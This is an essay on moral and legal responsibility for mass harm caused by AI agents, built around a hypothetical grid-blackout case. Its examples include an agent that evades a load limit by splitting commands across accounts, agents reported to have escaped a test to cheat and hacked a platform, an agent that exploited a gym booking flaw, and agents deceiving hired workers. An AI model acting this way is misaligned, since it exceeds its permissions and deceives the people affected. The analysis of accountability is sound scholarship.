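# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes mass harm

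## The people behind an AI agent and the meanings of responsibility

Who is responsible for the harm that AI agents cause is a question in philosophy, law and public policy. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, accounts or other software, with little human approval of each step. Several people and companies are involved in making and running any such agent. When it causes large-scale harm, it is often unclear which of them is responsible, and in what sense.

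In a hypothetical case, an AI agent manages a region's electricity demand, switching large loads such as cold stores and car chargers on and off to save money. Its commands cause a blackout in which 400 people die, and the losses total $20 billion. The developer, the company that trained the agent's model, has $5 billion in assets. The deployer, the business that set the agent's permissions and sells it, has $1 billion. The user, who gave the agent its task, has almost nothing. If all three handed over everything they own, the victims would still be about $14 billion short.

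The case comes in four variants:

- Variant A: the user wanted the blackout and used the agent to bring it about.
- Variant B: the user wanted lower electricity costs, and the agent took forbidden steps to get them.
- Variant C: the user ran a copy of the model from which a third person had removed the safeguards.
- Variant D: the agent pursued an aim that nobody gave it.

The deaths and the financial cost are the same in every variant, so any difference in who is responsible must come from how the harm came about. Much smaller events of this kind have already happened. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described a case similar to variant B. A user in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another customer's spot. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026)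 describes an incident closer to variant D. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, which surprised the people who had made them. The match with variant D is loose, because the agents were still trying to succeed on a test that people had set.

### What counts as an agent

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses four criteria. The system must do most of a task by itself, though it may return to the user for critical decisions. It must break a broad objective into smaller ones, which in practice meant using outside tools at least three times without a prompt for each use. It must be able to change things, for example through write access to a computer. It must also handle loose instructions across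 a range of related tasks. The blackout agent meets these criteria if it can work out its own switching plan from a request to cut costs, although the Index left out products made for a single domain.

An agent's power to change things matters most for responsibility. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if a person follows it, and that person can decide not to. An agent that can switch off a cold store can do harm without anyone acting on its advice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes that report's similar concern that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Of the 30 agents in the Index, four ran autonomously with no documented way for the user to stop them.

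Loose instructions cause a separate problem. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that every task description is incomplete, because foreseeing every scenario and writing it into the task would take an impossible amount of effort. For example, a user who asks an agent to lower electricity costs may not think to add that hospitals must keep their power.

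### What each party controls and knows

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes three parties behind an AI agent. The developer trains the model, which broadly determines what it can do and how it tends to behave. The deployer builds the larger system around the model by writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and designing the interface, and often knows the field of use better than the developer or the user. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal, and may have the most direct view of some of its actions. One company can fill two of these roles. Two companies can also share a role, such as when a second firm retrains a model for its own product.

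That scheme leaves out the jailbreaker, someone who gets a model to ignore its safeguards or gives others the means to do so. Jailbreakers are least constrained with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, another digest of the International AI Safety Report, mentions that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace. In variant C, a user who runs the altered copy on his own machines is also its deployer, and the company that sells the agent may have had no part in the blackout.

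Responsibility is hard to assign when several parties could have prevented the same harm. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose user asks it to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and which buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have kept the authority to spend money, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the sale. Each of them can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case someone is held responsible for an outcome that they could not reasonably have prevented. The same problem arises in the blackout, which also involves a party not included in the variants. The grid operator could have refused to let software move so much load without a human's consent.

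The companies that build and deploy an agent, however, may each know only part of how it will behave. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. They found that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Outsiders also learn little. At the end of 2025, 25 of the 30 agents in the Index had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 showed no sign of third-party testing. (The survey relied on public documents, so some of those companies may have run tests without disclosing them.) Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A deployer with only a model report would know how the model answers questions, but little about what it does with access to a power grid.

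Responsibility is harder to assign when agents delegate to other agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that an agent may spread one task over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. Better records and more reliable identification of agents might change that, and the American standards agency NIST made agent identity one of its priorities in February 2026.

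### Misuse and misaligned goals

Misuse, as in variant A, is harm that a person intentionally uses the agent to cause. A misaligned goal, as in variant D, is one that the agent pursues although no developer, deployer or user wanted it to. In variant B, the user and the agent shared a harmless aim, but the way the agent pursued it caused harm, so the case is neither misuse nor a misaligned goal. In variant C, the user's purpose is unclear, because someone might remove a safeguard either to cause a blackout or to get a cheaper bill.

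Many AI researchers draw the lines differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, defines misalignment as harm that an AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly. A system acts knowingly if the reason for the bad output lay in the system or its training, even if the system could not state that reason. The paper defines a mistake as harm that the system did not know would follow, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

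Under these definitions, variant B could be either misalignment or a mistake. If the agent's instructions included the prohibition and it overrode it to save money, Shah and colleagues would call that misalignment. If it obeyed all its rules but lacked a fact about the grid, they would call it a mistake. The difference affects who is responsible, since a defect in the model suggests the developer, while a missing fact suggests whoever should have supplied it. Shah and colleagues also warn that their categories overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human.

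Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making advanced AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they hold that some techniques could in principle avoid this. An agent that reliably does what its user wants would remove variant D, but it would also serve the user in variant A very well.

### Five senses of responsibility

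People who agree on every fact of the blackout can still disagree about who was responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart classified them in the twentieth century, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapted his list to AI systems. The adapted list has five senses if legal liability is split into criminal and civil liability.

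| Sense | The question about the blackout | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whose conduct was among the causes? | The conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the blackout |
| Moral blame | Who deserves reproach? | Being a cause, having been able to act otherwise, reasonable foresight, and a failure of the care that people owe one another |
| Criminal guilt | Whom may the state punish? | A prohibited act and, for most serious crimes, mens rea: intention, knowledge or recklessness |
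| Civil liability | Who has to pay? | Under negligence, a breach of a duty of care that caused harm of the kind the duty covers; under strict liability, harm even without a breach |
| Duty to prevent | Whose job was it to stop this beforehand? | A role with tasks or duties attached, which the holder can realistically carry out |

The causal test is easy to pass. In variant B, the user's request, the deployer's permissions, the model's tendencies and the state of the grid that day were together enough to black out the region, but no three of them would have been. All three parties are causes, so causal responsibility alone does not distinguish them. Porter and colleagues treat it as necessary for blame and for liability, but not sufficient for either.

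Liability requires that someone's conduct caused the harm, but not necessarily the conduct of the party who pays. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong.

Unlike the other four, the duty to prevent harm exists before anything goes wrong, and a company can fail to meet it even if no harm occurs.

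In one version of variant B, the user had read that the agent was safe, checked the first week's results and seen nothing odd. He is a cause of the blackout, but he could not reasonably have foreseen it, so he is not to blame under Porter and colleagues' conditions. He also lacked the intention, knowledge or recklessness needed to convict him of a serious crime. If he had instead ignored a warning that the agent was switching loads it had no permission to touch, he would be to blame, and perhaps reckless. He might also be civilly liable, because, as Gabison and Xian explain, American law can hold people liable for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. A court could then order him to pay, but the victims would collect almost nothing.

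If the deployer took every reasonable precaution, it owes nothing under negligence but still owes compensation under strict liability. Paying would not mean that anyone there deserved blame. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that strict liability usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and that one reason for it is that victims have difficulty proving a lack of care. Courts and legislators would have to decide whether managing a grid with an AI agent is such an activity.

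Suppose, finally, that the developer's staff skipped a test they had a duty to run, and that the test would have found no problem. They failed in their duty to prevent harm, but the omission did not cause the blackout. If the test would have shown that the model was prone to override prohibitions, and the company would then have fixed it, the same omission becomes a cause and possibly a ground for damages. Much of a real dispute would be about what the test would have shown and whether the company would have acted on it. Interface describes a related dispute over whether the user should have worded the task more carefully or the developer should have made sure that the agent could handle an ambiguous request.

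The agent itself was a cause of the harm in every variant. Porter and colleagues assume that it can be responsible only in the sense of causing an outcome or having tasks, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system counts it as a person.

Ordinary people do not share that assumption. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, as in variant A. In another, the user asked only for money and the system chose the means, as in variant B. In a third, the system chose both the goal and the means, as in variant D. About 160 people each read one version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

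| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking (like A) | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| AI chose the means (like B) | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and means (like D) | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the first version, participants considered the AI a substantial cause of the harm but thought it deserved much less blame. In the other two, they blamed it heavily and judged both versions almost alike, so a distinction that matters a great deal to AI researchers made little difference to them. Another group read a story with the roles reversed, in which an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks. They gave the human a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the same position.

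A further experiment added a developer who had either ignored a safety test or failed to run one. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly where the AI had chosen the means, and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The participants were recruited online and were reacting to a short story about theft, and people might react differently to 400 deaths. Their reactions still have some legal weight because, as Carro and Lagnado observe, courts often base decisions about causation on common sense.

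### Why the answer matters for deterrence

Shah and colleagues observe that societies keep deliberate, severe harm rare partly by stopping attacks before they happen and partly by threatening punishment, which works only if people expect someone to be punished. If the blackout has causes but there is nobody a court can punish or make pay, the next user, deployer or developer has less reason to take care. Philosophers call the absence of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap, and this case may leave one. The loss of deterrence would be most serious if the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right and some future technology could make mass destruction easy, because fear of the consequences would then have to restrain a very large number of people.

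## The argument that no one may be responsible

The idea of a responsibility gap is about two decades older than today's AI agents. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias began with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and so can control it. His example is a candle, whose instructions for use are common knowledge. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

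Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office elevator that keeps adapting to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The wait is also not a design flaw in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

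Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It does so for a reason, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and not by mistake. The programmers could not predict the attack, the commander did not choose the target, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish a machine in a way that counted as punishment. The argument that the two papers share has three premises and a conclusion:

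1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning system can neither control nor foresee its particular actions.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, when such a system does harm through an action of this kind, no one is responsible.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap in its morals and laws. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

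*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict what the agent will do. The agent may depart from its instructions because of a misaligned goal, an error, or text that an outsider planted for it to read. Krook adds that agents can now hire people online for physical jobs, and that these people may not know what they are contributing to. For example, an agent that manages electricity demand could hire an electrician to bypass a safety device and tell the electrician it was maintenance.

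Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while they operate, but the argument does not depend on such learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that opaque or very complicated systems can produce gaps even if they don't learn during use.

Variant B, in which the user only wanted lower costs, needs more detail to test the premises. Suppose the deployer had forbidden the agent to switch more than a tenth of the region's load at once, but the agent split its commands among several accounts, each of which stayed under the limit. When the price of electricity fell, it switched everything back on in the same minute, and the sudden demand brought down the grid. Nobody had asked for this or expected it.

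### Blame for releasing the agent

A driver who is too drunk to steer has no control of his car when it hits someone. People blame him anyway, because he had control when he decided to drive. Similarly, the deployer could not have stopped the agent within that minute, but months earlier it had freely decided to connect the agent to a large part of the region's demand, knowing that the agent was unpredictable.

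Matthias and Sparrow both anticipated this objection. Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from blame for the wait. Sparrow compares the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon with one who orders long-range artillery fire and accepts the risk that some shells will miss. He thinks the comparison holds as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. Once it chooses its own targets, he argues, the people who built and deployed it are no longer responsible for those choices, much as parents stop being responsible for what their grown children do.

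This answer assumes that if an action is really the machine's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. That seems wrong even for people. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer freely chose to commit it. Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers also weakens his argument. He observes that child soldiers make real decisions and that their commanders do not control them, yet the children are too young to be responsible for what they do. Most people would still blame the commander who armed them, and would not accept his lack of control as an excuse.

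The deployer might have kept control by requiring a person to approve every command. Matthias doubts that this is generally feasible, since a machine that needs an expert to check each decision is hardly worth having, and some machines act too fast for anyone to check. Sparrow accepts that human approval would solve the problem for a while, but he expects competition to lead to its removal. He also notes that the person making the final decision often relies on information prepared by another AI system. An employee who approved thousands of switching commands an hour, relying on the agent's own summary of them, would not have much control.

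So premise 1 is too strict. A person can be responsible for a harm they did not control if they controlled an earlier decision that risked it. In variant B, this means the deployer may be responsible after all, and so may the developer if it released the model for such work.

But it does so only if the decision was a bad one. If the deployer had tested the agent for a year, had good evidence that it prevented more outages than it caused, and had warned everyone concerned, then connecting it was reasonable and nobody is to blame for the release. Sparrow holds that if manufacturers disclose a known limitation, responsibility passes to whoever uses the system anyway. On that view, an AI agent's developer can warn the deployer and the deployer can warn the user, which leaves responsibility with the person least able to reduce the risk. But a user who clicked past a notice that agents make mistakes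 has hardly accepted responsibility for a blackout.

It is also hard to say how much blame a careless release deserves. Suppose a hundred deployers connected the same agent after the same inadequate tests, and only one of them caused a regional blackout. All hundred deserve equal blame if blame depends on the decision, but if it depends on the result, that one deserves far more because of bad luck. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It is just as hard to resolve for drunk drivers, most of whom get home without hitting anyone, so it gives no special reason to think that nobody is responsible when an AI agent causes harm.

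### Foreseeing a kind of harm

People seldom foresee an accident in detail, and this rarely excuses them. A man who leaves a loaded gun on a playground is responsible if he foresees that some child might find it, even if he doesn't know which one. Similarly, the deployer may be responsible even though no one there could have predicted that the agent would split its commands among accounts.

Matthias considered a version of this objection and rejected it. The manufacturer may know that 97% of its elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, he writes, but a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But a manufacturer can be responsible for a risk without having a guarantee against errors, and a careful one would look at the error rate when deciding whether to add a backup. His example of a robot dog has the same weakness. The dog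 discovers that it can save its battery by galloping, and it runs into a small child. The manufacturer may not have expected the gallop, but anyone can foresee that a robot moving around an apartment may hit a child, and the manufacturer could have limited its speed.

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behavior she cannot predict precisely. She makes no effort to anticipate the dangers, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible, because she should have tried. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can exist only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. On this view, variant A never leaves a gap, because a user who wanted the blackout is to blame for it however unpredictable the agent was.

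The same event belongs to many kinds of harm, so whether it was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Everyone could foresee that the agent would do some damage, but no one could foresee that it would divide its commands among several accounts and reverse them within one minute. "The agent got around a limit in order to save money" falls between these two descriptions. A company would never be to blame if it could always choose the narrowest description, and it would always lose if the victim could choose the broadest.

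A sensible way to choose is to ask what someone would have needed to foresee to take a precaution that would have worked. A cap on total load, enforced by equipment the agent could not reach, would have prevented the blackout however the agent got around its instructions. To see the need for the cap, the deployer only had to foresee that the agent might exceed its limit. After the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a security test to cheat on it, a company could hardly claim that this was unimaginable, though the claim would have been more believable in 2004. As more incidents become public, more kinds of harm become foreseeable, so ignorance is an excuse in fewer cases.

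Some versions of variant B survive this objection too. Suppose the deployer did install a separate cap, but the agent found a flaw in it that neither the manufacturer nor any independent tester had noticed. The deployer foresaw the right kind of harm and took a reasonable precaution, which failed. Or suppose only the developer knew how often the model evaded limits, and only the deployer knew the model would be managing a grid. Neither could have foreseen the blackout from what it knew. They may be to blame for not talking to each other, but perhaps not if each had good reason to think the other was handling the risk.

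The remaining argument is that no one may be responsible if everyone took reasonable care and the agent still caused a disaster. This claim is much narrower than what Matthias and Sparrow argued. How often such cases occur depends on how much care people can reasonably demand.

### The retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), distinguishes two things that victims may want, compensation and punishment. Compensation is the easier problem. Strict liability can provide it, or an insurance fund can pay instead. (In the blackout, a fund would have to find the $14 billion that the three parties do not have.) Punishment is harder to arrange, because people have to deserve it. Danaher's argument is roughly as follows:

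1. When someone suffers a harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more things, they will cause more harm.
3. Neither the robots nor the people who made them will usually deserve punishment for it.
4. So people will often want to punish someone when there is no one whom it would be right to punish.

He calls this mismatch the retribution gap. For the first step he relies on experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. He also cites the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to set punishments by what the offender deserves, even if they say they favor deterrence.

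The third step depends on a high threshold for deserving punishment. Danaher thinks only intention, recklessness or gross negligence meets it, not ordinary negligence. If the deployer in variant B was ordinarily negligent, Königs would say there is no gap, because someone is to blame. Danaher could agree that the deployer owes damages and still find a retribution gap, because in his view no one deserves punishment for the 400 deaths. He adds that large teams build these systems, so even where some blame is due, each person's share may be tiny compared with the harm.

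A strict believer in retribution might reply that nothing is missing, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but worries that people who still want someone punished may find a scapegoat, or lose respect for the courts and seek revenge themselves. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tires, apparently in retaliation.

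One proposal is to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who are held responsible for their troops' crimes. Danaher thinks this might work, and might make companies more careful, but he points to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for atrocities in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of what his troops were doing. Many people regard the sentence as unjust. A manager convicted over the blackout might have a similar complaint.

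People could also satisfy the desire by blaming the machine. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), which Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Hinds and colleagues found in 2004 that people also held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human. A robot's looks and explanations have little to do with whether it deserves blame, so these reactions are a poor guide to who deserves it. Danaher warns that a manufacturer could also exploit them by designing its robots to attract blame that ought to fall on the manufacturer.

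Something similar happened with Carro and Lagnado's hacking story, where participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the crime itself. Participants readily assigned blame, but much of it shifted to a party that no court can punish. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that public anger will keep users careful. The ratings do not show whether participants would have been satisfied if only the AI were punished, and a blame scale is not the best way to find out.

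### Four gaps instead of one

More can be missing after a disaster than punishment and compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, and each could arise in variant B.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is to blame for wrongdoing because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Every party has an honest excuse for not expecting what the agent did |
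| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | The deployer's engineers cannot tell the victims' families why the agent split its commands |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A regulator approved the agent on the strength of a private company's secret tests |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers regard savings as their job and the safety of the grid as someone else's |

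Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with culpability. Gaps in accountability have partly different causes from gaps in culpability, and filling one gap may leave another open. A court could convict a manager and compensate every family in full without anyone learning why the agent acted as it did. Sometimes the technology prevents an explanation, as when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis from an AI system. The obstacle can also be commercial. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who ran welfare systems for American states and could not, or would not, explain their systems' mistakes.

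The gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong and may contribute to the harm. The paper's example is a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their bad effects is not her job. Such a gap can occur without a machine that learns. Large organizations have long spread decisions over so many people that no one person is responsible for the result, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder to see what each of them did.

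### Sceptics about the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies to this argument into three groups: those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them but are not very concerned, and those who are concerned. Daniel Tigard is in the first group. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that technology creates no such gap and that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

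This is at least half right for variant B. The user, the deployer, the developer and the grid operator could each have done something to prevent the blackout, and it would be odd if none of them had to answer for it because so many could have prevented it. But all four may have taken reasonable care, in which case none of them is to blame.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Königs counts a case as a responsibility gap only if no one is responsible and the system's autonomy is the reason. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe a gap as a mismatch between how people assign responsibility and how they think they ought to. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments."

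How a responsibility gap is defined can matter in practice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then does harm. The owner may well have been careless to set it up without an end date. If so, Königs would see no gap, because someone was to blame, but the victims would still have nobody to sue or punish.

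Königs also asks believers in the gap what a person could do that would be blameless if an autonomous system then caused harm, but blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the same harm. If there is no such conduct, it is hard to see how the machine's autonomy could excuse anyone.

The best candidate for a real gap in responsibility may be conduct for which nobody has yet settled a standard of care. Simpson and Müller, two philosophers whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would treat AI the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. A builder who skips the load calculations has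 no excuse, but a deployer who tests an agent for only a month might have one if no one can say how long the test should have been. Such a gap would be real, but it would shrink as standards developed.

Königs also challenges others to explain why a gap would be bad. Under his limit on when gaps arise, they look fairly harmless, because anyone who was careless or malicious is still to blame. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap in responsibility that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply is largely about the meaning of "gap", and Königs has already allowed for it. He writes that if the word meant a problematic absence of responsibility, he would say that there are no gaps.

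Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If power is short and someone has to choose which district loses electricity, there may be no good answer, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare a person the blame. Variant B involves no such choice, since the user only wanted a lower bill. A gap there matters because it weakens deterrence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more easily people can legitimately escape blame, the less incentive they have to prevent harm. A company that expects to be excused for harm it didn't foresee has little reason to look for risks in advance.

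## The user who gave the instruction

In the blackout case, only the user decided what the agent was for. His instruction was one of the causes of 400 deaths in both variant A and variant B. Whether he committed a serious crime depends mostly on what he wanted and knew when he typed the instruction and while he could still withdraw it.

### The ladder of mental states

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, recognizes four guilty states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. They replace older terms such as "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Pennsylvania's statute, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 302. General requirements of culpability*, uses the same four and requires the specified state of mind for each material element of an offense. One person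 can therefore have one state of mind about the blackout and another about the deaths. The definitions below follow the summary in Legal Realist's *Mens Rea*.

| State of mind | Meaning | User in variant A | User in variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | Yes for the blackout; for the deaths only if he wanted them | No, he wanted a lower bill |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that the result will follow | Probably, for at least some deaths | Only if he knew that an outage was coming |
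| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Yes, at the very least | If he saw the danger and let the agent carry on |
| Negligence | He should have been aware of such a risk | Already on a higher rung | If a reasonable user would have seen the danger |

Criminal recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary mistake is not a crime. The user's mental state greatly affects the sentence. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone purposely, knowingly, or with a recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life is murder. Other reckless killings are manslaughter, and negligent killings are a lesser offense.

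The user in variant A would have little excuse even if he only wanted to embarrass the power company. A regional blackout cuts power to people who depend on ventilators at home, and anyone who plans a blackout either knows that some of them will probably die or has chosen not to care.

The user in variant B is not culpable if he saw nothing odd, but the agent's daily log could change that. If the log showed the agent sending commands from other accounts and he never opened it, he may have been negligent. If he read the log, understood it and left the agent running because his bill was falling, he was probably reckless, even though his instruction was innocent when he gave it.

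### Acting through an innocent agent

The user in variant A never touched the grid himself. Criminal law has long dealt with that defense through the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who commits a crime through someone who cannot be guilty of it counts as the perpetrator. For example, if a man hands a nurse a syringe of poison, tells her it is medicine and has her inject a patient, he is guilty of murder and the nurse is innocent.

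Australia's Criminal Code (Australian Government, 2024) now calls this "commission by proxy". A statute in the Cyber Policy Portal database requires the defendant to have the necessary state of mind for each physical element of the offense and to procure the conduct of "another person". To procure something is to bring it about, and a dictionary cited in *11.3 Innocent agency*, a commentary by Australia's Attorney-General's Department, adds "especially" by "unscrupulous or indirect means".

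An AI agent is not a person, so on a literal reading the doctrine does not cover it. This hardly matters in variant A, because an agent that is not a person is a tool, and someone who kills with a tool is a killer, whether the tool is a knife or a bomb on a timer. The doctrine is more useful when the agent hires people. Krook thinks these workers' liability probably depends on what they knew. An electrician who honestly believed he was doing maintenance would be innocent, and a prosecutor could try to treat his act as the act of the user who wanted the blackout, even if the two had never heard of each other.

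An AI agent chooses its own means, unlike a bomb on a timer, which does only what its maker set it to do. This changes little for homicide, because the crime is causing death with a guilty mind, by whatever method. It matters more for other crimes the agent commits while carrying out the attack. Suppose the agent in variant A paid for the attack by emptying strangers' bank accounts. The user intended a blackout, but if he never thought about theft, he lacks the state of mind for it.

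The doctrine doesn't help a prosecutor in variant B. It treats the agent's act as the user's, but the user must also have a guilty mind, and wanting a lower bill doesn't qualify. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a similar example from copyright. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy huge amounts of protected material. The paper argues that such a general prompt is not evidence of specific knowledge or of willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. It proposes that courts examine how the system operates, such as how it pursues goals, and trace those features back to human choices. That could be useful against a developer or a deployer, but less so against a user who typed one sentence, because that sentence is most of the evidence.

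### The fitness class case

A one-sentence request can be hard to interpret, as the Australian fitness class case shows. The fullest account is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. A man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate other programs, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. He asked his agent to book gym classes, and it found that it could book them months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It reported that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do, and that Andrew was now third.

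Andrew told the agent to put the person back, but it could not, because the booking software checked a customer's identity before adding them to a waitlist, though not before removing them. He then had the agent report the flaw to the software's provider. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses.

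The order of events is also uncertain, and it affects how responsible Andrew is. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes a version in which Andrew asks to move up and the agent then reports the removal. According to The Next Web, ABC News, which broke the story, put the removal before the request. If so, the request did not cause the removal, and Andrew had asked only for a booking when it happened.

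If Andrew asked first, his intention is open to dispute. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) traced the hack to an innocuous request to book a class. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget sided with Andrew and wondered whether he was supposed to specify no hacking when he asked for a gym class. Bonk's point is good for the original booking, which hundreds of people make every week, but weaker for the waitlist, since nobody can move from fourth to first without someone else losing their place. Still, Andrew asked whether it was possible, and a human receptionist would have said no. His attempt to reverse the removal also suggests he had not wanted it.

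By the time the user asked about the waitlist, he had apparently learned that the agent had got around one of the gym's limits. That was a warning, and he was well placed to understand it because he works in the AI business. A court deciding whether he was negligent would ask what a reasonable user would have foreseen after that warning. To find him reckless, it would need evidence that he himself noticed the risk and went ahead.

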